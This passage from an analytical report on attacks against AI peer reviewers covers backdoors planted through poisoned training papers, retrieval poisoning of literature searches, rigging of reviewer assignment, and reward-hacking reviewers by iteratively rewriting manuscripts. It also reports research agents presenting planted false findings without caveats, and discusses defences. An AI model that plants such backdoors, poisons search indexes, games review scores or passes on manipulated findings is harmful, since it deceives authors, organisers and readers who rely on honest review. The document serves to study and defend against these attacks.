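| Result | Worked at every model size | 8–56% of test papers, after clean review training |

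These results do not conflict, because the number of poisoned examples is different from their share of the dataset. The same 250 examples are half of a dataset of 500, 11 percent of one with 2,247, and 0.25 percent of one with 100,000. Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and added clean text. Li, Li and colleagues increased the poisoned share, which normally means both more poisoned examples and fewer clean ones. Their experiment therefore cannot show which of the two changes made the attack more successful.

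It is unclear how many poisoned examples the review model saw. If the dataset contained all 2,247 pairs, poisoning 10 and 50 percent of them would mean about 225 and 1,124 examples. The attack would then have succeeded only 8 percent of the time with close to 250 poisoned examples, so biasing a review would be much harder than producing gibberish. However, the researchers also say that they limited training to one million tokens. A full paper often runs to 10,000 tokens or more, so the limit would allow at most about 100 papers, half of them poisoned in the strongest attack. About 50 poisoned examples would then have been enough for 56 percent success.

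Differences in training stage alone cannot explain the contrast. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. But the number needed may depend on the planted behaviour, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned examples. Their result does not prove that 250 preprints could make a chatbot praise an author's papers.

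A backdoor planted during pretraining also has to survive the later training that turns the model into a useful assistant. In a supplementary experiment by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor did not survive. They warn that they tested fairly small models and that earlier work found backdoors more persistent in larger ones, although those backdoors were planted after pretraining.

### Older attacks on the assignment of reviewers

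Authors had reasons to manipulate conference software long before language models wrote reviews. Large conferences use automatic systems to assign papers to reviewers, partly by comparing each submission with the reviewers' earlier publications. An author who gets a friend as a reviewer can expect a favourable report. In 2017 and 2019, security researchers showed that altered fonts in a PDF could get a paper assigned to a chosen reviewer.

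*Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) describes a broader attack by Eisenhofer and colleagues (2023), who edited bibliographies, replaced words with synonyms, introduced spelling mistakes and added topical keywords to select some reviewers and remove others. They tested the attack on 32 papers and 165 reviewers. Changes to the visible text alone succeeded less than 70 percent of the time, so the strongest versions also relied on PDF tricks. The attack changed only the submission, not the reviewers' stored data.

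Hsieh and colleagues added an attack on the stored data. Many conferences let reviewers choose which of their publications the matching system uses. A colluding reviewer deletes every paper from their profile except the one most similar to a friend's submission, and the friend then rewrites the submission's abstract to resemble that paper more closely. The researchers tested this on 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023, using SPECTER, a widely used matching model that compares titles and abstracts.

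The reviewers initially ranked 101st in similarity to the target paper. Changing only the profile moved the reviewer into the top five in 41 percent of cases, and changing both the profile and the abstract did so in about 92 percent. A top-five rank doesn't guarantee assignment, which also depends on workloads and conflicts of interest, but most papers get three to six reviewers. The conference platform has since introduced safeguards, and at least one major conference has used them.

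Reviewers can also manipulate their bids, which tell the conference which papers they want to review. The conference stores these bids, so this attack too leaves the submission unchanged. *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (2021) found a realistic assignment system very vulnerable to dishonest bids. It proposed training a model of reviewers' preferences on the bids instead of assigning papers directly from them. Dishonest bids then become poisoned training data in the strict sense, which the system is designed to withstand. But Hsieh and colleagues point out that the system treats text similarity as ground truth, and they showed that colluders can manipulate text similarity too.

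Apart from that proposed system, none of these attacks changes what a model has learned. They could still make data poisoning easier, because a colluding author and reviewer can together supply the marked paper and the favourable review that make up a training example. Hsieh and colleagues did not study this possibility.

### What checks on the data and the model can establish

As of February 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues knew of no confirmed attack on datasets of academic papers. This is only weak reassurance, because a successful backdoor would be hard to notice. A few papers would get better reviews than they deserved, which also happens without any attack.

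A developer can keep provenance records of where each document came from, when it was collected and how it has changed since. These records help the developer exclude files that someone altered after publication. If a poisoned document turns up later, they also show which models were trained on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues recommend logging every decision to filter or exclude a document for a similar reason. But provenance records cannot establish that a document was written honestly. If the author put the trigger into the paper before submitting it, the record will correctly show an authentic paper from a real conference. The record for a colluding reviewer's favourable report would also show no sign of tampering.

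Data audits, which look for suspicious patterns in the documents, should easily catch AutoBackdoor's most successful review attack, in which half the papers contained the same sentence or paragraph and all received the same verdict. A few hundred varied documents among billions are much harder to find. In AutoBackdoor's fast-food task, a GPT-4 judge detected almost all the prompts with crude triggers, such as nonsense words, but only 5 to 8 percent of those with triggers the agent had written. The agent's trigger was the phrase "fast food" in questions about fast food, so little about the prompts looked suspicious. Even searching all the training text for the unwanted response may miss an attack. Souly and colleagues cite a method by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) that taught a model a specific response without including it in the training text.

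Organisers can also test the finished model by inserting possible triggers into papers and comparing the reviews with those of the originals. They would need to repeat the test on a model they trust, since a sentence that calls a study a milestone might raise the score even without a backdoor. Unchanged scores show only that the tested phrases are harmless. Even phrases close to the real trigger may not expose the backdoor, because the fine-tuned models in the experiments by Souly and colleagues usually behaved normally when given a similar trigger. General performance tests are no better at exposing a backdoor, since a poisoned model's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks differed from the clean model's by at most one percentage point.

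After further training on clean data, the AutoBackdoor review attack succeeded on none of 100 test papers, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent. The result is encouraging, but Li, Li and colleagues knew the trigger and could check that it had stopped working. A developer who suspects an unknown backdoor cannot do this check, and also needs new reviews that are certain to be clean. In AutoBackdoor's other tasks, training on 200 general clean examples still left success rates of 73 percent for the brand recommendation and 69 percent for a planted false fact.

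A conference that fine-tunes its own model can have people inspect a few thousand pairs of papers and reviews. It usually can't inspect the pretraining text of the model it starts from, so it has to rely on the developer's checks.

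## How a biased selection of literature moves an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer trained on clean data can still write a distorted review if it reads a biased selection of other papers alongside the manuscript. An attacker can bias that selection through retrieval poisoning, which means planting texts in the literature that the reviewer searches.

This search can find earlier work for judging novelty, methods that the authors should have compared with their own, and papers that appeared after the model's training ended.

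### From the manuscript to the search results

*NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) describes a prototype that scores a manuscript's novelty from 1 to 5. A language model identifies the manuscript's central task and at most two contributions that its authors claim, and turns them into search queries. The system converts each query, and the title and abstract of every paper in the database, into embeddings and ranks the papers by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. It also ranks the papers by how many words they share with the query. It then merges the two rankings and passes the top *k* papers to the model, which compares them with the manuscript. In the published example, *k* is ten for each contribution.

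Authors can influence this search without planting anything. NoveltyScope looks for contributions in prominent places such as the abstract and conclusion, so an author who stresses two original ideas there may keep a third, unoriginal idea out of the comparison. The system in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) adds the papers a manuscript cites to its list of candidates, which lets the author choose part of that list directly.

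A small *k* helps an attacker who does plant texts. Suppose, for example, that *k* is 5, the database contains a million honest papers, and the attacker adds three texts that closely resemble the expected query.

| Rank | Before the attack (similarity) | After the attack (similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper A (0.82) | Planted text 1 (0.85) |
| 2 | Paper B (0.79) | Paper A (0.82) |
| 3 | Paper C (0.77) | Planted text 2 (0.81) |
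| 4 | Paper D (0.74) | Paper B (0.79) |
| 5 | Paper E (0.71) | Planted text 3 (0.78) |

The planted texts make up 0.0003 percent of the database but 60 percent of what the model reads. They have also pushed out papers C, D and E. If paper C had already published the manuscript's main idea, that paper would no longer reach the model. With a *k* of 20, the planted texts would make up only 15 percent of the results, and paper C would still be among them. The size of the database matters less than the number of genuine papers close to the query, because the planted texts have to outrank those papers.

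### Two conditions for an attack

Research on retrieval poisoning began with chatbots that answer factual questions. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions for a successful attack. The search must place the planted text among the top *k* results, and the text must then lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question would rank very high but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to make it rank high in the search and one to lead the model to the attacker's answer.

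In an experiment, an attacker planted five texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million texts. On one set of questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 97 percent of the time, although the attacker could neither read the database nor query the model or the search software.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) set a harder test, with only one planted text per question and a limit on how unnatural it could sound. In a collection of 361,000 passages, the planted text reached the top ten for 84.6 percent of the questions, and the model endorsed the false answer for 57.5 percent. The model thus endorsed the false answer for about two thirds of the planted texts that reached the top ten. When Qian repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with one text per question and a stricter definition of success, it succeeded 48.2 percent of the time. The original 97 percent seems to depend a good deal on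 the number of planted texts and how success was counted.

Qian's main test model was Llama 2, which is now very old, and the other three were not much newer. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested more recent systems, though with planted datasets instead of papers. They altered real datasets to support false conclusions, gave them misleading descriptions, and placed them where AI research agents could find them. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received a research question that mentioned no dataset.

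The agents retrieved the altered data in 84 percent of 450 runs. In 49.6 percent, the final report presented the false finding without a caveat, and agents flagged the manipulation in only 6 percent. Agents that found both the original and the altered dataset sometimes questioned the original. Adding genuine sources to the search results may therefore not be enough to offset the planted ones.

None of these experiments involved peer review. A single retrieved text can supply the whole answer to a factual question, but an AI reviewer also reads the manuscript, and its score depends on much more than earlier work, so a planted text would presumably influence it less. However, the search terms come from the manuscript, so authors who attack the review of their own paper can predict them quite well. Someone who wants to get a competitor's paper rejected has to know what it says and then plant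 a text that appears to be an earlier source of the same idea.

No one appears to have published an end-to-end attack on an AI reviewer's search, from a planted paper to a changed score.

### What slanted summaries did to review scores

The experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing this effect. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, 25 each from the talks, spotlights, posters and rejections. After removing anything that identified the authors, they had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score each paper from 0 to 10. They then repeated the reviews with summaries of related work that portrayed the field as either flourishing or stagnant.

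The study's three other probes changed the stated prestige of the laboratory, the confidence of the paper's claims, and the authors' reply to the review. The table shows the average change in score for all four probes, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| What changed | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable summaries of the field | +0.16 (+0.02 to +0.29) | +0.03 (−0.11 to +0.16) |
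| Unfavourable summaries of the field | −0.06 (−0.21 to +0.10) | −0.31 (−0.46 to −0.17) |
| Leading laboratory | +0.21 (+0.12 to +0.29) | +0.29 (+0.21 to +0.38) |
| Little-known institution | −0.85 (−0.97 to −0.74) | −0.59 (−0.70 to −0.47) |
| Cautious wording | −0.52 (−0.62 to −0.41) | −0.26 (−0.35 to −0.17) |
| Neutral wording | −0.03 (−0.11 to +0.05) | −0.07 (−0.15 to +0.01) |
| Bold wording | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.02) | −0.24 (−0.38 to −0.10) |
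| Confident reply without evidence | +0.42 (+0.35 to +0.48) | +0.65 (+0.58 to +0.71) |

Two of the four shifts from slanted summaries are not statistically significant, since their intervals include zero. Gemini's increase of 0.16 is barely significant, and probably would not be after a correction for four comparisons. Only GPT 5.1's drop of 0.31 is a solid result. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that neither model stayed neutral, which is a rather strong reading of these numbers.

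They do not describe a version with neutral summaries, so part of each shift could come from adding any text at all. Comparing the favourable version with the unfavourable one avoids this problem. The gap between them is 0.22 points for Gemini and 0.34 for GPT, which suggests that both models react to the slant, but only slightly.

The researchers put the summaries directly into the models' input and did not attack a search index. They therefore assumed the first of the two conditions and tested only the second. The summaries gave a general opinion of the field. A planted paper that claims the manuscript's exact idea could lower its novelty score more, but the experiment did not measure that effect.

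A shift of a few tenths of a point would matter mainly for borderline papers, but slanted literature could affect every borderline paper on the topic.

The other probes had larger effects than the slanted summaries. Averaged over both models, the slanted summaries changed the score by about +0.1 and −0.2 points, while a statement that the paper came from a little-known institution lowered it by 0.72, cautious wording lowered it by 0.39, and a confident reply with no new evidence raised it by 0.53.

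Some of the paper's descriptions of these probes don't match its own numbers. It says the penalty for low prestige was more than four times the bonus for high prestige. This is true of Gemini, but the averages over both models, −0.72 and +0.25, give a ratio of about three. It also describes the scores for bold wording as nearly the same as those for the original, but with GPT 5.1, bold wording lowered scores by 0.24 points, almost as much as cautious wording did (0.26). The paper reports that no score fell after the evidence-free reply, but it gives the share that rose as 81 percent in the text and 89 percent in a figure caption, without explaining the difference.

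### When one missing paper changes the verdict

A literature search can mislead a novelty check by missing relevant work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested this with short research proposals instead of full manuscripts. They took 95 papers accepted as spotlights at ICML 2026 and had a language model rewrite each one as four proposals that looked new. The rewrites ranged from lightly reworded to thoroughly disguised, but all of them copied existing work.

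Each novelty check then judged the 380 proposals twice, first with access to the source paper and up to 19 related papers, then with the source paper removed. The researchers also tested the checks on 400 AI-generated ideas that a good check should let pass, because they were missing from the available literature but later research at least partly realised them.

Most of the checks came from automated research systems, which use them to filter their own ideas. One check followed the method of *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses the novelty of papers, and the researchers developed another, ClaimNov, themselves.

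| Novelty check | Copies rejected, source available | Copies rejected, source removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| OpenNovelty-style | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |

With the OpenNovelty-style check, removing one paper out of 20 reversed the verdict on at least 341 of the 380 copies. The check worked correctly, because the proposals were new compared with the papers it was given. Anyone who can keep the closest earlier paper out of the results can therefore make copied work look original. In the invented example above, three planted texts did this to paper C, though none contained a false statement.

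The removal hardly changed the decisions of the filter by Si and colleagues, but only because the filter rejects nearly everything, including 96 percent of the ideas that researchers later pursued. Its apparent resistance, like that of some models that ignored hidden instructions, came from doing the task badly.

Liu and colleagues used fixed lists of papers and no attacker, so they did not test how easily someone could push a paper out of a real search. Their results on 160 older ICLR submissions suggest that this may be easy. For each submission, a human reviewer had named an earlier paper that already contained one of its contributions. The researchers put that earlier paper in a pool with up to 19 others. Ranking by embeddings placed it first in only 37 percent of cases, and ranking by shared words did so in 26 percent. A search that returned the top ten papers would find it more often,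 but a real database contains millions of papers instead of 20.

The usual rate of such misses is unknown. *OpenNovelty* explains that nobody has a reliable list of which papers a search should find for a given manuscript, and proposes building one from published reviews. Until such a list exists, organisers can't easily tell whether an attacker pushed a paper out of the results or the search just missed it.

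Novelty scores are also unreliable without any attack. Tian and Liang tested NoveltyScope on 50 papers, ten for each score from 1 to 5, and compared its scores with scores based on expert reviews. The four versions that used a language model were off by 1.16 to 1.48 points on average. A program that always answered 3 would have been off by 1.2 points on this sample, and only one of the four versions did better.

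### Invented and retracted papers

Even without an attacker, the literature contains material that can mislead an AI reviewer. Language models sometimes invent references, and authors who use these models don't always check the references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1 percent of the papers scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. The data come from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, though its staff checked each case by hand.

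*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counts about 300 papers with invented references among 17,842 from three language-processing conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025, or 1.7 percent. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. At the field's largest affected conference, the number of such references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. These numbers are small, but *Testing Our Foundations* counted only references it could prove false.

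An invented reference can make an unsupported claim in a manuscript look supported. If the manuscript is published, the reference may also enter a citation database, and a later search could then return a record of a paper that never existed. Wang, Li and colleagues discuss how papers, corrections and citations feed back into search systems and AI reviewers. They caution that this reuse alone does not prove a self-reinforcing loop, because proof would require tracing a particular item from one system to the next.

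Retracted papers do exist, which makes them harder to filter out, and copies often remain online without a retraction notice. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82 to 88 percent of them as not retracted, but made only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles. An AI reviewer that relies on its memory would therefore treat most retracted work as valid. In a novelty check, this could hurt an honest author, because a fabricated study that claimed a result first would make a later, genuine demonstration look like a repetition.

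### Defences

*Curated indexes.* The operator can restrict the search to a collection it has checked. NoveltyScope uses a closed collection of this kind, fixed in advance. Wang, Liu and colleagues recommend screening documents for unusual patterns before they enter the index. However, judging novelty requires the newest work, much of which exists only as preprints, and an index without them would make some unoriginal papers look new. Each text also has more influence in a small collection. Qian found that planted texts reached the top ten less often in a collection of 21 million passages (74.2 percent) than in a smaller one, so a large index gives some protection.

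Combining two search methods may help a little against planted texts. NoveltyScope gives each paper 1/(60 + rank) points from each method and adds them up. A paper that ranks tenth in both gets 0.029 points, while one that ranks first in one and hundredth in the other gets 0.023. A planted text therefore has to match the query in both wording and meaning. An attacker who borrows whole phrases from the target paper might match both.

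*Showing the sources.* A human reviewer can check a verdict more easily if the system lists the papers behind it. When NoveltyScope reports that an earlier paper anticipates a contribution, it has to quote matching passages from both papers. The software then searches the stored texts for the quotations and discounts the claim if it can't find them. This catches quotations that the model made up, but it doesn't catch planted papers, because they do contain the quoted passages. The reviewer also can't tell from a list of sources which relevant papers are missing. NoveltyScope partly allows for this by instructing the model not to treat sparse search results as evidence of novelty.

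Wang, Spinde and colleagues point out that authors need to know how a review was produced in order to contest it, but the same information makes manipulation easier. For example, if a conference names the database its AI reviewer searches, attackers know where to plant their texts.

*Agreement across sources.* The system can give less weight to a claim that only one text supports. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, checks what a review says about novelty against papers from the search engine Semantic Scholar. It averages the results for the three most relevant papers, so that one misleading match counts for less. Averaging is an awkward fit for novelty, because one earlier paper can be enough to show that an idea is not new. If one paper matches perfectly and two equally relevant ones don't match at all, the average is one third, whether the perfect match is a planted fake or the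 true source.

Qian tested a stronger version in which the model considers each retrieved text separately before the system combines the answers. Together with changes to the search, this reduced the attack's success rate from 57.5 to 25.6 percent but made the system six times slower. The best combination reduced the rate to 21.3 percent. These tests used one planted text per question. Where planted texts outnumber genuine ones, as in the invented example, agreement would favour the attacker.

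*Checking that cited works exist.* *HalluCitation Matters* compares the title of every reference with a database, and a person then checks those without a match. This works for references that a model made up entirely, but it would miss an example in *Testing Our Foundations* that has a real title, the correct venue and none of the right authors. The comparison therefore has to include the authors. The method also takes a lot of human work. Of 464 suspicious references in that study, the researchers confirmed only 30 as invented. Looking up each work in a current record of retractions would deal with the problem that Thelwall found.

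A planted preprint would pass both checks, since it exists and nobody has retracted it. The provenance audit by Gyevnár and colleagues goes further. Their agents were warned about poisoning and checked whether papers cite a dataset, whether other people use it, whether its statistics look odd and whether it conflicts with related data. In 150 runs, none of the agents' reports presented the false finding without a caveat, compared with 16.7 percent when the agents were only told to behave like careful scientists. The agents still used the altered data in 40 percent of the audited runs. Conflicts with other datasets and odd statistics were the most useful warning signs. An abstract contains few numbers to compare, so an audit of planted papers would probably catch less.

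## Rewriting a paper to raise its AI score

An author can reward-hack an AI reviewer by repeatedly revising a manuscript and keeping whatever raises the score, even if the research is no better. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) connects this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Developers can run a similar search for higher scores while training a model, but here the author changes only the manuscript.

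### Why the best of ten scores is misleading

AI reviewers don't always give the same paper the same score. When Hatzel and colleagues had four open models review papers three times with identical instructions, the three scores did not all match for 40.5 percent of the papers. An author who rewrites a paper several times and keeps the highest-scoring version can therefore get a higher score even if no rewrite is better than the original.

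Suppose a paper's scores average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and none of ten rewrites changes this distribution. The author gets one review of each rewrite, with scores of 4.6, 5.3, 4.9, 5.8, 4.3, 5.1, 5.0, 4.5, 5.4 and 5.1. The fourth rewrite seems to have gained 0.8 points, but the difference is due to chance.

On a bell curve, 93.3 percent of scores lie below the point 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The chance that all ten scores lie below that point is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50 percent, so in about half of such searches the best score is more than 1.5 standard deviations too high. This bonus averages 1.54 standard deviations, which is 0.77 points in this example.

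New reviews of the winning rewrite would average 5.0 again. A study therefore has to measure the gain on reviews that played no part in choosing the wording. Averaging several reviews of each rewrite also shrinks the bonus that comes from picking the highest-scoring one. With six reviews each, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the bonus falls to about 0.3 points.

### Rewording only the abstract

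In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5 percent of each paper's text. Their main test used 80 rejected conference papers. Half were human-written and came from ICLR 2025, and half were AI-generated and came from Agents4Science 2025, a conference that accepts such work.

In each round, a language model usually wrote four new versions of the abstract, and the same model reviewed the paper six times with each version. The version with the highest average score became the starting point for the next round if it beat the current one. The search ran for five rounds, which took about five minutes and cost about one dollar for a typical conference paper.

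The researchers tried three strategies: rephrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and strengthening the claims. They compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the final version. These reviews were apparently new, since the search used six per version. They counted an attack as successful if chance alone would produce so large a rise in the average score less than 5 percent of the time.

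About 38 percent of the papers met this standard. Their scores rose by an average of 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages leave out the papers that fell short, so the average gain over all papers must have been smaller.

The 38 percent is also inflated because a paper counts as a success if any of the three strategies worked. Even if all three rewordings were useless, at least one would pass its test up to 15 percent of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that, ignoring statistical significance, the best of the three strategies raised the score of more than 60 percent of the papers. That number alone is not evidence of an effect. If the original and the three rewordings were equally good, the original would score highest a quarter of the time, so at least one rewording would beat it in 75 percent of cases, or fewer if there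 were ties.

The attack was less effective on 20 medical papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. Writing a new abstract succeeded on four of them with Gemini and one with GPT. The GPT result is what chance would produce. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the abstract has less influence in longer papers. In these papers, it made up only 1.5 percent of the text.

Papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected had the easiest scores to raise. More than half of the attacks on them succeeded, compared with fewer than 30 percent on borderline papers. Chance may explain part of this difference, because a paper that first scored low by bad luck tends to score higher the next time.

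Only the abstract changed, so the body of the paper still describes the same research. The evidence that the abstract kept its meaning is weaker. A language model checked this only for the first strategy, and the same model had written the new versions. The prompt for writing a new abstract forbade unsupported claims, but the researchers do not describe checking whether the model obeyed.

### Revising everything except the evidence

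Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, let an AI agent revise almost the whole paper. They divided each manuscript into three zones:

- The agent could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, as long as it added no unsupported scientific claims.
- It could rephrase the methods and the analysis of the results but had to preserve the facts.
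- It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

The papers came from a collection of more than 500 unpublished preprints, which the reviewing models were unlikely to have seen in training. In each of up to eight rounds, the agent read three reviews, listed the recurring complaints and chose from more than 20 strategies for answering them. It then edited the paper and obtained three new reviews. It kept the new version only if these reviews were more favourable overall, judging by both the scores and the written comments.

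Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the average score rose by at least 1 point out of 10.

| Reviewing model | Score before | Score after | Average gain | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | +1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | +1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | +0.91 | 58.4% |
| Average | 4.37 | 5.57 | +1.21 | 75.1% |

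On the ICLR scale that the models used, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. With the two Claude models, the average paper moved from a clear rejection to just below the threshold. Scores for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments stopped rising at about 5.0 to 5.5, so these gaps still affected the scores.

The researchers compared their system with simpler methods on a subset of the papers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, a single rewrite of the paper raised the score by 0.33 points, and a repeated search over abstracts raised it by 0.46. An agent that revised the full paper eight times without using the reviews to choose its strategies raised it by 0.90, and the complete system raised it by 1.53. The methods ranked in the same order with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but all the gains were smaller.

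Yang and colleagues do not describe reviewing the winning version again, so the gains in the table probably include some luck from choosing the best of eight rounds. That luck should add about 0.2 points at most, because scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points and each result averaged three reviews.

A test with other models gives firmer evidence, because it required new reviews. When a model not used in the search reviewed the revised papers, scores rose by an average of 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 on the same subset with the model used in the search. The gain varied widely between pairs of models. Papers revised for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.93 points when Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed them, but papers revised for GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed them.

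The claim that the revisions left the science unchanged is harder to accept. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. They rated five aspects from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same). The experimental setup scored 1.93 and the method 1.87, but the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97. By the researchers' own threshold, 20 of the 30 pairs preserved the scientific content.

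The audit shows that the agent mostly left the experiments unchanged but often changed the conclusions drawn from them. Yang and colleagues treat the low score for conclusions as a matter of framing, but a paper's main claims are part of its scientific content, and a reviewer should judge whether the evidence supports them.

### A single rewrite

Baumann and colleagues tested the cheapest version of the attack, which they call paper laundering. They gave a language model a paper's source text and one AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper for a higher score, which cost about 25 cents per paper. They used 60 papers from ICLR 2026 and 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

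The score rose by 0.45 points on average. Baumann and colleagues set no threshold for success on an individual paper, but the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. There was only one rewrite, so the increase can't be the result of picking the version that happened to score highest.

This experiment controlled the content least. The prompts instructed the model to keep all figures, tables and citations, but also to add missing comparisons and answer the reviewer's questions. Some of the additions were interpretations that the reported experiments did not support. One of the four prompts called for phrasing to work as a "jailbreak" against AI reviewers. The result shows that an automated rewrite raises scores, but not how much of the gain came from presentation alone.

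Laundering also made the papers more alike, raising the average embedding similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers by 6.5 percent. Baumann and colleagues warn that papers would converge on the style AI reviewers reward if many authors used such rewrites.

### Which changes move the score

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the agent kept 30.8 percent of all rounds. It kept 49.3 percent of those in which it had repositioned the paper against earlier work, and 44.9 percent of those in which it had expanded the discussion. The rate was slightly below average for rounds with local polishing (27.8 percent) or new algorithm boxes (26.5 percent). The agent chose the strategies itself and often used several at once, so these figures can't separate their effects.

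Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested how six aspects of a paper's writing affect its AI review score. They took 120 ICLR 2026 papers, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper, changing one aspect at a time, once in each of two opposite directions. Five models then reviewed the rewritten papers under a standard and a strict prompt. The table shows the average change from the original score across all these combinations.

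| Aspect and the two directions | First direction | Opposite direction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: more or less emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty: assertive or cautious claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope: broad or narrow framing | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions: highlighted or woven into the text | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical language: formal or plain | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
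| Vocabulary and sentences: complex or simple | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The gap is the most useful column because any rewrite, in either direction, may shift the score a little. The gap also removes most of the effect of a first score that was high or low by chance. Li, Wang and colleagues found that low scores tended to rise after a rewrite and high scores tended to fall, a pattern that random variation alone would also produce.

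The language itself had little effect, but the models responded to how strongly a paper presented its results and originality. Modest framing lowered scores more than assertive framing raised them. This fits the earlier probe by Wang, Liu and colleagues, in which cautious wording lowered scores. An author who describes a result with proper restraint may therefore score lower than one who overstates it, even if neither is trying to manipulate the review.

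Highlighting contributions has only a small effect in the controlled comparison in the table above, even though a stronger list of contributions appeared in 87.2 percent of the first successful rounds in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The strategy may look the most powerful in that experiment simply because the agent used it in most of its early rounds.

More elaborate rewriting did not reliably raise the score further. Rewriting a paper in the favourable direction on all six aspects at once produced substantial gains with Opus 4.8 but almost none with GPT-5.5. Giving the model an AI review to work from was no more consistently effective than asking it to rewrite the paper a second time without one. Li, Wang and colleagues used a program to check that citations, figures and equations survived, but relied on the prompt to preserve the meaning.

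### When repeated revision barely helps

Hatzel and colleagues used the largest collection of papers and found much smaller effects. The 984 papers had been submitted to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system shared by language-processing conferences. One open model, Qwen3.6-35B, both reviewed and edited each paper over ten rounds. As a control, which the other experiments lacked, the researchers also had the model review the unedited papers ten times.

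| Instructions to the editing model | Score higher | Same | Score lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing, only repeated reviews | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| General improvement, based on the laundering prompt | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Acceptance at any cost, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

*Review Arcade* reports in its abstract that gaming raised the scores of 36 percent of the papers. But the scores of 27 percent rose without any editing, so the edits explain only a modest part of that figure. Cosmetic changes had a small but statistically significant benefit. The other two settings had no significant effect across all papers by the study's strict standard, although permission to invent evidence produced a significant gain among the rejected ones. The model mostly added methodological detail instead of fabricating results, perhaps because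 its safety training discouraged it from fabricating.

These results don't refute the larger gains found by Yang and colleagues. In *Review Arcade*, the model kept editing the latest version whether or not the previous edit had raised the score, so it lacked the advantage of an author who discards failed edits. The reviewing models and rating scales also differed. The ARR scale runs from 1 to 5 in half points, so a small improvement may leave the score unchanged.

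Asking an AI reviewer for comments and following them is therefore a weak way to raise a paper's score. A search that tests each revision and keeps only those that raise the score seems to work much better, at least with the Claude and GPT models tested.

### Does clearer writing deserve a better score?

Some of the increase may be legitimate. A reviewer who understands a paper better should often rate it higher, and ICLR's review form includes a rating for presentation. Yang and colleagues accept that clearer writing can justify a more favourable review, but argue that the models scored better presentation as if it were better science.

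In one example, a paper proposed a new way to measure how well software simplifies complex data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave it 3 out of 10 and listed six weaknesses. After a revision that did not change the experiments, the model gave it 6.

| Weakness in the first review | What the revision did | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Only two datasets | Called them "complementary data regimes" | Milder criticism, and the datasets also appeared as a strength |
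| Close agreement with an existing measure, so the new one may add little | Described the two as complementary | Criticism gone |
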